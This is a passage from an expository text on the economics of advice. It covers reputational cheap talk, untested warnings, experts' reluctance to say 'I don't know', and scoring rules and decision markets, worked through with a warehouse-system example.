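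In Sobel's model, the adviser has perfect information, so a false statement proves dishonesty. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend the model to advisers whose information is sometimes wrong. They show that dishonest advisers can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out, because honest advisers also make mistakes.

A made-up example shows how slowly trust can fall. Suppose an honest adviser is right 70 per cent of the time. A dishonest adviser has equally good information but one time in five says the opposite of what it suggests, and so is right 62 per cent of the time. A client who is 90 per cent sure that the adviser is honest should still be 88 per cent sure after seeing one wrong prediction, and 90 per cent sure again after two correct ones.

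The client could punish every wrong warning, whether it was a lie or a mistake, but too much punishment silences honest advisers. Suppose the adviser in the numerical example has evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time, and loses 10 whenever somebody shows that an alternative the adviser warned against was sound.

- If the evidence suggests that the alternative is sound, the adviser thinks this is 78 per cent likely. A dishonest warning costs 7.8*d* on average, so *d* has to be at least 0.26 to prevent it.
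- If the evidence suggests that the alternative is unsound, there is still a 39 per cent chance that it is sound. An honest warning costs 3.9*d* on average, so the adviser will not give one if *d* is above 0.51.

### Why an adviser judged on accuracy may hide a surprise

Advisers with no stake in the decision may still misreport what they find, because they want people to think they are competent. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies experts who care only about appearing competent. A client hears the expert's report, later sees what happened, and uses both to judge how good the expert's information was. Even with this later check, such experts usually don't report exactly what they found.

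Suppose the managers hire an independent consultant. They already think there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival's system will fail under a full load. The consultant's tests give the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and they indicate that the system will work. The probability that it will work is now

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37.

The consultant still thinks failure is more likely, with a probability of 0.63. If the managers expect an honest report, the consultant is more likely to look right by claiming that the tests indicated failure.

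Suppose that half of all consultants run tests that are right 90 per cent of the time and the other half run tests that are right 50 per cent of the time, which gives the average of 70 per cent. A consultant who turns out to be right has a 0.64 probability of belonging to the more accurate group, and one who turns out to be wrong has a 0.17 probability. Reporting the surprising result gives the consultant an expected reputation of 0.34, while hiding it gives 0.47.

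The managers can work this out too, so they will expect the consultant to predict failure whatever the tests show. They therefore learn nothing from the report, and the consultant's reputation stays at 0.5.

In this two-outcome case, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that honest reporting is possible only if the client's starting probability is between one minus the expert's average accuracy and that accuracy. For the consultant, that range is 0.3 to 0.7. The chooser in the numerical example starts at 0.6, so the same consultant could be honest with them. Advice of this kind cannot be honest when the client already firmly expects the untested alternative to fail or to succeed.

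Hiding one surprising result may do little harm. If both possible mistakes are equally harmful, the managers should still reject a system that has a 37 per cent chance of working. But if two consultants run independent tests and both find that the system works, the combined results would raise the probability to 58 per cent, and the managers should install it. If each consultant hides the surprising result, the managers can't combine them. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, hiring several experts with independent information doesn't remove the problem, even if the experts care about how their reputations compare.

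When experts have evidence more detailed than a yes or no, they almost never report it with full honesty. They tend to shift their reports towards what people expect, because an extreme prediction makes them look poorly informed. In one version of the model, they can still credibly say whether their evidence lies above or below the expected value, but not by how much. Experts can instead exaggerate if they know how able they are and clients expect to hear their overall estimate, because better experts hold more extreme views and others want to look like them.

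### Why an honest adviser may avoid giving a warning

Concern for reputation can also lead an adviser to misreport when the client worries about bias. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a foreign policy analyst during the Cold War who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism. The analyst may give bad advice on Cuba so that people will listen to them on other subjects.

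The managers' consultant could be in a similar position. Suppose some consultants secretly want the old supplier to keep the contract, while the rest want what is best for the managers. A consultant who warns against the rival's system then looks more likely to be biased, even if the warning is correct.

In Morris's model, the adviser gives advice twice, on separate questions, and the client learns the truth after each decision. Each question has two equally likely answers, and each decision is a matter of degree. In the warehouse example, suppose the consultant's evidence is right 75 per cent of the time, half of all consultants are honest, and biased ones always warn against the new system. The managers start with a 0.5 probability that the consultant is honest and revise it as follows.

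| What the consultant says | What the managers learn later | Probability that the consultant is honest |
|---|---|---|
| The new system is dangerous | It was dangerous | 0.43 |
| The new system is dangerous | It was safe | 0.20 |
| The new system is safe | Either result | 1 |

Even a correct warning lowers the consultant's reputation, because when the system is dangerous, a biased consultant always warns, while an honest one does so 75 per cent of the time. Calling the system safe proves honesty, because no biased consultant would do it. An honest consultant who has found a danger can therefore gain trust by hiding it.

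An honest consultant would hide the danger only if future influence mattered a great deal. If the two decisions are equally important to biased consultants, Morris's formulas imply that the second must matter to an honest consultant about twelve times as much as the first. This could happen when a client asks about a minor purchase at the start of a long relationship. Advisers may have other reasons to care about seeming unbiased, such as promotion or political ambition.

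If the later decision is important enough, the first round of advice conveys no information. Honest advisers give fewer warnings, so a warning becomes a stronger sign of bias, and clients pay less attention to it. Biased advisers then have less to gain from giving warnings.

Reputation can also help the client in the same model. Biased advisers may sometimes tell the truth to protect their reputations, and the client may learn who is biased before the second decision. Morris shows that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss from missing honest warnings, depending on the model's parameters.

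He also describes cases in which the problem disappears or shrinks. If advisers can prove afterwards what evidence they had, reputation can keep them honest. A dated test report would let the managers distinguish a consultant who found a real warning sign from one who invented it, even if the system later worked. An adviser who dislikes lying is also more likely to give the warning.

In *Good Lies*, Pavesi and Scotti (2017) combine the two kinds of reputation by making the client uncertain about both the adviser's competence and the adviser's bias. Advisers who care strongly about future work can then tell the truth, whether or not they are biased, because an adviser who turns out to be right looks competent. Morris's result that advice breaks down completely therefore depends on the client being uncertain only about bias.

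In this model, though, if biased and unbiased advisers both tell the truth, the client can't tell who is biased. Pavesi and Scotti find that a client who cares mostly about future decisions may do better if biased advisers sometimes lie now, because they will then make more mistakes, which helps the client identify and replace them. This is of little use to managers who make one large decision every ten years.

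The model also has equilibria in which clients judge advisers only by what they recommend. In one example, a patient leaves any doctor who recommends a treatment the doctor would profit from. An unbiased doctor then never recommends it, even to a patient who needs it. Managers who dismiss every consultant who defends the old supplier could lose honest warnings in the same way.

### Checking a claim about a probability

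In all these models, the client eventually learns whether the adviser was right. But many warnings are about probabilities, which are difficult to check even if the client tries the alternative. If a supplier says that a rival's system has a 30 per cent chance of failing in any one trial, a successful trial doesn't contradict the warning, because the supplier expected success 70 per cent of the time.

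The managers could run more trials. If the claimed failure rate *p* is correct and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *p* = 0.3, this is 5.8 per cent after eight trials and 4.0 per cent after nine. The managers therefore need nine trials without a failure to get a result that would have less than a 5 per cent chance if the supplier's claim were true. Smaller risks take much longer to check because they require more trials.

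| Claimed chance of failure per trial | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the supplier claims a 1 per cent risk of a serious breakdown each year, one trial lasts a year, so the managers would need 299 years without a breakdown. They could instead watch 299 warehouses for one year, provided that breakdowns at different sites are independent. But a fault in the shared software could stop all of them at once, so 299 sites would then provide much less evidence than 299 separate trials.

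The 5 per cent limit protects an honest adviser from most unlucky results, but it also leaves many exaggerations undetected. Suppose the managers run nine trials and conclude that the supplier lied if none fails. Their chance of catching a lying supplier depends on the system's true failure rate.

- If the true rate is 5 per cent, all nine trials succeed with probability 0.63, so *d* = 0.63.
- If the true rate is 15 per cent, *d* = 0.23.
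- If the true rate is 20 per cent, *d* = 0.13.

With *G* = 2 and *L* = 10, the supplier would not claim a rate of 30 per cent if the true rate was 5 or 15 per cent. A supplier who knew that the rate was 20 per cent would make the claim, because *d* is below 0.2. To prevent this, the managers could run nineteen trials and blame the supplier if there were two failures or fewer. This test catches the exaggeration with probability 0.24 and blames an honest supplier less than 5 per cent of the time. Deterring small exaggerations therefore takes far more trials than deterring large ones, though even a small one may change the managers' decision.

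A supplier can avoid the test by not giving a number, because no run of successes can contradict a statement that the system "could fail". If managers ask for a failure rate, and the conditions and period it covers, they at least have something to compare with later results.

They can also ask how the supplier arrived at the rate. Nobody can have measured a 1 per cent annual risk directly in a system without users. The supplier may have inferred it from a design fault or from similar systems, or it may have guessed.

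### Getting experts to say "I don't know"

An expert who is asked an impossible question may guess because saying "I don't know" looks like incompetence. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) quotes the basketball executive Daryl Morey on his job interview with the consulting firm McKinsey. The interviewers told him he was not certain enough in his opinions, and he replied that this was because he wasn't certain.

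In their model, a question has two possible answers, and the available information may not be enough to answer it. Competent experts learn the answer if there is enough information and recognise when there is not. Incompetent experts learn neither the answer nor whether anyone could have found it. Both types want the client to think they are competent.

Suppose that half of the experts are competent, 40 per cent of questions are answerable, and one of the two answers has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If everyone were honest, 80 per cent of experts would say "I don't know". These would be the incompetent half and the 30 per cent who were competent but had been given unanswerable questions. An expert who said this would therefore have a 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 probability of being competent.

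Now suppose the client expects honesty and checks only whether answers turn out to be correct. An expert who guesses the likelier answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right and looking certainly competent. Backus and Little argue that a wrong guess should leave the expert looking no worse than an admission of ignorance. A competent expert with an unanswerable question has the same reasons to guess as an incompetent one, so the client can conclude only that the expert didn't know. The expected reputation from guessing is then at least

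0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.75,

twice what the expert gets by saying "I don't know". Experts who don't know will always guess, and their guesses make the answers of those who do know less useful. The client can check every outcome and still never hear anyone admit ignorance.

The result changes if the client also finds out whether the question was answerable. Competent experts can then safely say "I don't know" to an unanswerable question, because the client will learn that nobody could have answered it. A guess would show that they had claimed knowledge nobody could have. Incompetent experts can't tell whether a question is answerable. If they say "I don't know", their expected reputation is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, since the client will recognize their incompetence if the question was answerable. A guess helps only if the question was answerable and the guess is right, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24,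 so incompetent experts admit ignorance too.

This full honesty depends on how many questions are answerable. If half were answerable, incompetent experts would get 0.25 by admitting ignorance and could get 0.30 by guessing, so some of them would guess. Competent experts would still be honest.

Checking may restrain misreporting even if the client never sees the outcome and learns only whether the question was answerable. If experts care slightly about the quality of the decision as well as about their reputations, and 40 per cent of questions are answerable, there is an equilibrium in which competent experts are always honest and incompetent ones admit ignorance 80 per cent of the time. If experts cared only about their reputations, this check could still lead competent ones to admit ignorance, but those who knew the answer would not reveal it.

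Backus and Little suggest that other experts could do the checking, since they can judge whether a question was answerable without answering it themselves. The managers could ask independent engineers whether anyone could predict the new system's behaviour under a full load from the information available before installation. The engineers could assess this even if the managers followed the warning and never installed the system.

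Unlike the experts in the model, the supplier has a financial interest in keeping the old system. It may care more about the contract than about a reputation for competence, so it might claim to know about a danger even when it expects reviewers to object. If the reviewers found that nobody could have known, the managers would have good reason to disregard the supplier's certainty, but they still wouldn't know whether the rival's system was sound.

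## Why a warning that is followed is seldom tested

If the warehouse managers follow their supplier's warning and renew the old contract, they lose their own chance to test the warning. They might still learn whether it was true if, for example, another company installed the system, or a former employee of the supplier revealed that its engineers had examined the system and found nothing wrong.

In the previous section's calculations, a false warning had the same chance of being exposed whether or not the chooser followed it. From here on, *d* is the chance that somebody exposes a false warning after the chooser follows it. If the chooser tries the alternative instead, we assume that a false warning is always exposed.

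### Solving the example

Let *d* be 0.1, and suppose the chooser follows a share *h* of all warnings. When the chooser follows a false warning, the adviser gains 2 and has a 10 per cent chance of losing 10, which leaves 1 on average. When the chooser tries the alternative anyway, the adviser gains nothing and loses 10. A false warning is therefore worth

*h* × 1 − (1 − *h*) × 10 = 11*h* − 10.

Telling the truth is worth 0, so the adviser is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when *h* is 10/11. The adviser would always lie if the chooser followed more warnings than that, and would never lie if the chooser followed fewer. In equilibrium, the chooser follows ten warnings out of eleven and tries the alternative after the other one.

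As in the previous section, the adviser warns against two thirds of the sound alternatives, so half of all warnings are false. On average, 110 decisions would have the following results.

| What the adviser knows and says | Decisions | Chooser keeps the tested option | Chooser tries the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is sound, and the adviser says so | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| It is sound, but the adviser warns against it | 44 | 40 | 4 |
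| It is unsound, and the adviser warns against it | 44 | 40 | 4 |

The chooser gains 1 from each of the 26 sound alternatives tried and loses 1 on each of the 4 unsound ones, for a total of 22 over 110 decisions. That averages 0.2 per decision, the same as with no adviser. The adviser does better, gaining 160 from the 80 times the chooser keeps the tested option and losing only 80 from exposed lies.

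Of the 44 false warnings, 4 are discovered because the chooser tries the alternative and 4 in some other way. Nobody discovers the other 36, so the adviser's record can look far better than it is. Half of the 80 warnings that the chooser follows are false, but only 4 are found to be false. A client who counted the other 76 as correct would think the adviser was right 95 per cent of the time.

When a trial was no more revealing than keeping the tested option, the chooser followed only half of the warnings. If a trial is certain to expose a lie, testing one warning in eleven is enough to keep the adviser from always lying. The chooser could do better by committing in advance to more trials, but once a warning is as likely to be true as false, the person running one more trial gains nothing from it on average.

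As before, raising *d* doesn't help the chooser until *d* reaches 0.2, when the adviser becomes honest and the chooser's expected value rises to 0.6. When *d* is 0.15, the chooser follows 95 per cent of warnings, but the adviser still lies in two thirds of the sound cases and the chooser's expected value is still 0.2.

The chooser in the example would try the alternative without advice, but many people start out more doubtful. Suppose the chooser thinks the alternative has a 0.4 probability of being sound, so without advice they would keep the tested option and get 0. Suppose also that they would still try the alternative if the adviser called it sound.

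If *d* is 0.1, this adviser warns against every sound alternative. The chooser learns nothing from the warnings, still thinks the probability of soundness is 0.4, and follows all of them. Each false warning is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to the adviser. The chooser gets 0, but would have got 0.4 with honest advice. In 100 decisions, the adviser gives 40 false warnings, and 4 of them are exposed. The chooser never tries an alternative, so only outside events can reveal a lie.

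### Advisers who gain nothing from the old option

Even an adviser with no stake in the tested option may prefer that nobody tries the alternative. An early version of this idea, in Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), concerned managers who choose projects themselves. Their talent affects whether their investments succeed, but nobody knows for certain how talented they are. They have a reason to pass up risky projects, because the results might lower other people's opinion of them.

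A company could try to get around this by asking outside consultants which projects to take on. In *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, Camara and Dupuis (2019) show that this may not work if the consultants also have careers to protect. They give the example of an investor, Jamal, whose adviser, Sarah, tells him not to invest in a start-up. If the start-up finds no other funding, Jamal will never learn whether it would have been profitable, and so whether Sarah was right.

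In the model, a product is either good or poor, and an expert receives imperfect information about which it is. Nobody, including the expert, knows how accurate this information is. The expert reports to possible buyers, who revise their beliefs about the product and decide whether to buy it. The more of them buy, the more they all learn about its quality. They then compare the report with what they have learned and revise their opinion of the expert, who wants that opinion to be as high as possible.

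Camara and Dupuis first solve a simple version in which the audience learns the truth if, after the report, it thinks the product is likely enough to be good, and otherwise learns nothing. If the expert's information is right 70 per cent of the time on average, whether the expert can be honest depends on what the audience thought before the report.

- If people will buy whatever the expert says, they always learn the truth. The expert can be honest when the starting probability that the product is good is between 0.3 and 0.7, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model.
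- If nobody will buy even after a favourable report, people can judge the report only by whether it fits what they already believed. The expert can be honest only if the starting probability is exactly 0.5.
- If a favourable report leads people to buy and an unfavourable one stops them, the expert can be honest only when the starting probability is between 0.5 and 0.7.

The example of the independent consultant from the previous section, whose tests are right 70 per cent of the time, shows why the range shrinks when an unfavourable report prevents a trial. The consultant's reputation is again 0.64 after a correct report and 0.17 after a wrong one. Suppose the managers initially think the rival's system has a 0.4 probability of working, and will install it if the probability after the report is at least 0.4.

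The tests indicate that the system will work, which raises the consultant's own estimate of the probability that it will to 0.61. If the managers were going to learn the truth in any case, the consultant would be honest, because an honest report would give the consultant an expected reputation of 0.46 and a false warning would give 0.35.

But a warning stops the installation, so nothing happens later to correct managers who believe it. They think the system had a 78 per cent chance of failing, so the consultant was probably right, and this gives the consultant a reputation of 0.54. A consultant who thinks the system will probably work therefore does better by warning against it, and the managers again learn nothing from the report.

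The same consultant could honestly advise the chooser in the numerical example, who starts at 0.6. A false warning would contradict what this chooser believed and leave the consultant with a reputation of 0.46, compared with 0.54 for an honest favourable report. So when experts care only about looking competent, the clients who most need to hear good news about an alternative are the least likely to get it.

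Camara and Dupuis call this a barrier to entry. Experts can't credibly recommend new products that people already doubt, so established companies keep an advantage. A film critic who admires a film by a little-known director may still write a bad review, because readers who stay at home can't disagree with it. A referee who advises a journal to reject a paper can be fairly sure that it will remain obscure. (These are illustrations of the model, not measurements of what critics and referees do.)

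The barrier remains when the amount the audience learns increases gradually with its belief in the product. Part of it also remains when experts know how accurate they are. In the most informative equilibrium of that version, the more accurate experts always report their findings, and the less accurate ones hide favourable findings about products that people doubt.

A second consultant may help. Suppose both run independent tests, and the managers install the system if the two reports conflict, because their probability then returns to 0.4. A consultant whose tests are favourable knows that the other's probably are too, so a false warning may not prevent the installation. A false warning now gives an expected reputation of 0.42, less than the 0.46 from an honest report, so both consultants can be honest. But Camara and Dupuis also find that a second expert makes matters worse when one warning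 would not have stopped the trial but two would.

### How a better reputation can make an adviser less credible

The more a client trusts an expert, the more strongly the client will react to the expert's warning, and this can make the warning less reliable. Suppose the managers would gain three times as much from a successful new system as they would lose from a failed one. They should install it if it has at least a 25 per cent chance of working. As before, they initially put that chance at 40 per cent.

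If a client asks a consultant whose tests are right 65 per cent of the time on average, a warning lowers the client's estimate of the chance that the system works to 26 per cent. The client installs it anyway and finds out whether it works. This consultant can't avoid being judged by the result, so they may as well report what their tests indicated.

If they ask a consultant with an average accuracy of 70 per cent, a warning lowers their estimate of the system's chance of success to 22 per cent, and they don't install it. This consultant can avoid being judged by giving a warning, and will hide a favourable result to do so. Camara and Dupuis call this the "guru effect", and show that in the simple version of their model it arises only when people initially think the product is more likely to be poor than good. In this example, consultants can be honest if their average accuracy is between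 60 per cent and two thirds. Below 60 per cent, even a consultant with a favourable result would think that the system will probably fail, and would predict failure to look competent.

Managers deciding alone gain little from the less accurate consultant's honesty, since they install the system whatever the consultant says. Honesty is more useful in a market with many buyers, where an honest bad review can warn off the most cautious while enough others buy the product to show whether the review was right.

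### How sure an expert has to be

In Camara and Dupuis's model, the expert's evidence is either favourable or unfavourable. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, let the strength of the evidence vary and work out how strong it must be before an expert will recommend a risky option. In their model, the client always accepts safe advice and is more likely to accept risky advice when the expert has a better reputation. People see whether the risky option succeeds only if the client tries it.

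Let *p* be the expert's estimate of the probability of success. A visible success is worth Δ<sub>s</sub> to the expert's reputation, and a visible failure changes its value by Δ<sub>f</sub>, which is negative. The client may also pay a bonus *b* if the risky option succeeds. Compared with safe advice, a risky recommendation that the client accepts is worth

*p*(Δ<sub>s</sub> + *b*) + (1 − *p*)Δ<sub>f</sub>.

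The expert recommends the risky option if this is positive, which means that *p* has to be above

−Δ<sub>f</sub> / (Δ<sub>s</sub> + *b* − Δ<sub>f</sub>).

Suppose the expert gains 2 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so Δ<sub>s</sub> = 2 and Δ<sub>f</sub> = −6. With no bonus, the expert recommends a trial only if the probability of success is at least 6/8 = 0.75. The chooser in the numerical example should try any alternative with a probability above 0.5. If the probability is between 0.5 and 0.75, the expert advises against a trial that would benefit the chooser on average.

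A bonus of 4 lowers the required probability to 6/12 = 0.5, which is what the chooser wants. A bonus of 12 would be too large, because the expert would then recommend anything with more than a 30 per cent chance of success.

The formula doesn't include the probability that the client accepts a risky recommendation. If a committee rejects half of these recommendations, it halves both the expected reward and the expected penalty, so the expert makes the same recommendations as before. The company runs half as many trials, so it learns about its experts more slowly.

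Lukyanov and Vlasova also find that experts become more cautious as their reputation improves, if the penalty for failure grows enough compared with the reward for success. For example, a famous consultant who would gain 1 from another success and lose 9 from a failure would recommend a risky option only if its probability of success were at least 0.9. Lukyanov and Vlasova suggest this could explain why senior experts seem to recommend risky options less often than junior ones but succeed more often when they do. They offer no data on this, and they give a counterexample in which the rewards of success grow faster and well-known experts take more risks.

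Clients' trust in an expert may make a failure more revealing. *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) assumes that success requires both a sound option and hard work by the client, and that clients work harder for experts they trust. Suppose an alternative has a 60 per cent chance of being sound, and a sound alternative succeeds only half the time when the client is half-hearted. If it fails after a half-hearted effort, the chance that it was sound is still 43 per cent. If the client instead works hard enough that a sound alternative is certain to succeed, a failure proves that the expert was wrong.

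### Whether safe advice leaves a reputation unchanged

Safe advice can change an expert's reputation even when nobody tests it, because the advice itself is evidence about the expert. In the consultant's case above, an untested warning raised the consultant's reputation from 0.50 to 0.54 when it agreed with what the managers expected, and lowered it to 0.46 when it did not. Lukyanov and Vlasova leave out this effect in both papers by assuming that safe advice does not affect reputation, since it produces no result to judge.

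The assumption also conflicts with the rest of the model if clients reason correctly. Suppose there is no bonus, the client tries everything the expert recommends, and the expert values reputation in proportion to its level. An expert whose evidence is just strong enough to justify recommending the risky option does equally well with either recommendation. Experts with stronger evidence expect to do better by recommending the risky option, so those who recommend it end up with a better reputation, on average, than those who recommend the safe one. Clients who reason correctly can't expect their opinion of experts to rise or fall on average, so if risky advice tends to raise it, safe advice must lower it.

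Lukyanov and Vlasova's example, in which the evidence follows a bell curve, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that half of all experts are more able than the rest, and that the alternative is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each expert sees a score that is higher on average for sound alternatives than for unsound ones, by two standard deviations for the more able experts and one for the rest. Experts don't know how able they are, and they recommend the alternative if they think it has at least a 75 per cent chance of being sound.

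About 69 per cent of the more able experts will then give safe advice, compared with 75 per cent of the less able ones, because better information more often provides strong evidence in favour of the alternative. Safe advice therefore lowers an expert's reputation from 0.50 to 0.48. A risky recommendation raises it to 0.60 if the alternative succeeds and lowers it to 0.27 if it fails.

Experts still have a reason for caution, because the penalty for safe advice is small compared with the penalty for a visible failure. But the formula overstates how cautious they are. In the earlier example, a success was worth 2 and a failure carried a penalty of 6. If safe advice carried a penalty of 1, the required probability would fall from 0.75 to 0.63.

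The penalty is larger when experts know how good they are. *When Second Opinions Hurt* (Liu and Sanyal, 2012) models this case with a government that asks an expert whether to carry out a reform, which is as likely to succeed as to fail. Strong experts know whether it will succeed, and weak experts have information that is right more than half the time. If the government keeps the status quo, it never learns whether the reform would have worked.

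In Liu and Sanyal's model, strong experts always report what they know, but weak ones sometimes hide evidence in favour of the reform because its failure would prove that they were weak. If half of all experts are strong and weak ones are right 60 per cent of the time, a weak expert with favourable evidence recommends the reform only two thirds of the time. Recommending the status quo lowers an expert's reputation from 0.50 to 0.43, because weak experts recommend it more often than strong ones.

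### Why experts recommend more reforms that can be cancelled

Liu and Sanyal find that weak experts recommend a reform more often if the government can cancel it after it has started. This seems at first to contradict the idea that experts avoid trials.

In the model, the government receives early news after it starts the reform. The news is always bad if the reform would fail, but it is sometimes bad even if the reform would succeed. If the government cancels the reform after bad news, it never finds out whether the reform would have succeeded. In a 2011 draft of the same paper, Liu and Sanyal point out that the government can't tell whether the expert or the early news was wrong.

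A weak expert can exploit this doubt. Suppose 80 per cent of the reforms that would succeed produce good early news. A failed reform would lower the expert's reputation to 0, but a cancelled one lowers it only to 0.30. As a result, weak experts with favourable evidence recommend the reform 88 per cent of the time instead of 67. If the early news were perfectly accurate, a cancellation would prove the expert wrong, and weak experts would be as cautious as before.

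Experts in this model avoid being proved wrong. They can do this by recommending either the status quo or a reform that the government will abandon at the first sign of trouble, so they are not opposed to trials as such. An exit clause in the contract for the rival's warehouse system might make an independent consultant more willing to recommend it. But if the managers used the clause after a difficult first month, they would not know whether the system or their own preparations had been at fault.

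An exit clause would not make the old supplier more honest. The supplier wants to keep the contract and would be glad to see the trial abandoned early. It could even present the cancellation as proof that its warning was right.

The option to cancel can also leave the government worse off. Suppose that a successful reform is worth 1 to the government, a failed one costs 1.4, and starting any reform costs 0.5. Without early news, the government can expect 0.048 from taking advice. If 80 per cent of good reforms produce good early news, it can expect 0.071. If only 74 per cent do, it can expect slightly less than 0.048, because it starts more reforms on the advice of weak experts and then cancels too many good ones. Liu and Sanyal suggest that a government in this position could put an official known to favour the reform in charge of it, so that weak experts expect the reform to run its full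 course.

### Precautions that hide whether a warning was right

People can also heed a warning and still choose the alternative. The managers might install the rival's system but buy twice the recommended computing capacity and keep a repair team on site. If the system runs smoothly, they won't know whether it would have failed without these precautions.

Lashkery and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation without a Control Group*, study an adviser who warns a series of project teams that a standard method may not be enough for their task. Each team can use the standard method, which fails if the warning was right, or a more expensive intensive method, which always works. Only using the standard method directly tests the warning, and if the project then fails, the adviser's reputation improves. Nobody in the model lies, and neither the adviser nor the teams know how accurate the warnings are.

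In their numerical example, a completed project is worth 1. The standard method costs 0.10 and the intensive method costs 0.76. Warnings from a more able adviser are right 75 per cent of the time, and those from a less able one are right 60 per cent of the time. Let *r* be the probability that the adviser is more able. A team then expects the standard method to fail with probability 0.6 + 0.15*r*, so it compares

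1 − (0.6 + 0.15*r*) − 0.10 = 0.3 − 0.15*r*

with the 0.24 it would get from the intensive method. It uses the standard method if *r* is below 2/5.

Teams learn the standard method by watching the previous team use it. A team that couldn't watch would have to work the method out for itself, which would lower its payoff by a further 0.01, so it uses the method only if the adviser's reputation, *r*, is below 1/3. When *r* is between 1/3 and 2/5, only a team that already knows the method will test the warning.

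Suppose the adviser starts with a reputation of 0.31. The first team uses the standard method and fails, which raises the adviser's reputation to 0.36. The second team has learned the method by watching the first, so it would test the next warning too. Lashkery and Lukyanov find an equilibrium in which the adviser withholds the second team's project. Nobody uses the standard method during the gap, so the third team has not learned it. The adviser then releases a project to the third team, which chooses the intensive method.

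The adviser gives up a worthwhile project to face weaker tests later. Because losing reputation hurts this adviser more than an equal gain helps, a revealing test is unwelcome even though it is as fair as any other. Lashkery and Lukyanov confirm that the gap is worthwhile because know-how is lost. If the next team still knew the standard method after the gap, the adviser would prefer to release the project at once.

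Under the intensive method, an outside review produces evidence about a warning in only one of every hundred projects on average. A less able adviser's reputation will eventually fall below 1/3, and teams will then return to the standard method. In the example, this takes 500 projects on average.

Lashkery and Lukyanov stress that this figure comes from their example and is not a prediction about real companies. They show that such an equilibrium can exist, not that it is the only one or that advisers often behave this way. The adviser in their model also decides whether a team can do a project at all, whereas the managers can buy the rival's system without the warehouse supplier's permission.

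If the managers rely on the old supplier for another ten years, they may no longer employ anyone who knows how to install a different system. Testing the supplier's warning would then cost more, and they would be more likely to accept it untested or to pay for precautions that keep them from learning whether it was true.

Precautions would also change the numerical example, which assumed that a trial always exposes a false warning. Suppose that precautions reduce the chance of exposure to 10 per cent and the other numbers stay the same. A false warning is then worth *h* × 1 − (1 − *h*) × 1 to the adviser, which is zero when *h* is one half. To keep the adviser from lying every time, the chooser must now try the alternative after half of all warnings instead of one in eleven.

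## Paying for honest forecasts about options that are not chosen

The advisers so far have misreported because they wanted to keep a contract or to look competent. Suppose the warehouse managers find an adviser who has neither motive and cares only about the fee. They ask for the probability that each system will run for the year without a serious breakdown, and they pay more for a more accurate forecast. This adviser may still lie, because the managers use the forecasts to choose a system and only see results from the one they choose.

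### Paying for accuracy

A *scoring rule* is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the forecast and the observed outcome. A rule is *proper* if forecasters can never expect to earn more by reporting something they don't believe, and *strictly proper* if they always expect to earn less by doing so. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out that a flat $5 payment is proper but gives forecasters no reason to be accurate.

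A common strictly proper rule, the *quadratic score*, pays

2*p*(ω) − Σ*p*²,

where *p*(ω) is the forecast probability of the outcome that occurred, and Σ*p*² is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast.

Suppose an adviser thinks the rival's system has a 60 per cent chance of working. An honest forecast pays 0.68 if the system works and 0.28 if it fails, which averages 0.52. A forecast of 90 per cent would pay 0.98 if the system works and −0.62 if it fails, which averages 0.34. When there are two possible outcomes, misstating a probability by *x* lowers the expected payment by 2*x*².

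That is enough to keep a weather forecaster honest, because the forecast doesn't affect tomorrow's weather. In the numerical example, however, the forecast determines which result the chooser sees. Suppose the adviser has no stake in the decision and, like the chooser, thinks the alternative has a 0.6 probability of being sound. If the chooser tries it, an honest forecast earns 0.52 on average. If the chooser keeps the tested option, whose result everyone can predict, the adviser's forecast of that result earns 1.

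The adviser therefore does better by giving the alternative a 0.4 probability of being sound. The chooser keeps the tested option and misses an expected gain of 0.2, and nobody ever checks the figure of 0.4. A chooser who understood this would have to ignore the warning. (If the adviser knew for certain whether the alternative was sound, either forecast would earn 1, and there would be nothing to gain from lying.)

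### The solar and wind example

Chen and colleagues give an example in which the lie goes further. It uses a *prediction market*, in which forecasters take turns revising a public forecast. Each earns the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced, so they gain only by improving the forecast. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, which run one such market for each option and use the final forecasts to choose an option. He suggested cancelling the markets for the options that were not chosen.

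A company is deciding whether to invest in solar or wind energy and will pick whichever has the higher forecast chance of making a profit. One last expert has yet to give a forecast.

| | Market's current forecast of a profit | Expert's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The expert has valuable information that the market is far too optimistic about solar. If the expert honestly lowers the solar forecast to 1/3, the company chooses wind and cancels the solar market. The expert has not improved the wind forecast, so the payment is 0.

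The expert can instead lower the solar forecast to 1/3 and also claim that wind has no chance of making a profit. The company then chooses solar. If solar makes a loss, which the expert thinks has a probability of 2/3, the correction earns 2/3. If solar makes a profit, it costs the expert 2/3. The expected payment is

(2/3 × 2/3) − (1/3 × 2/3) = 2/9.

The false claim about wind costs the expert nothing, because the company has cancelled that market. The company's chance of a profit falls from 40 to 33 per cent, even though the expert had no preference between solar and wind. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes such manipulation as costless after the fact, and experimenters have tested whether traders take advantage of this.

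### Why a better formula does not help

Othman and Sandholm, in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), showed that no scoring rule can be strictly proper if the forecasts alone determine which option the chooser takes. The reason is easiest to see with two consultants who both think the present warehouse system has an 80 per cent chance of a good year. One gives the rival's system a 60 per cent chance and the other 10 per cent. The managers will keep the present system after either report.

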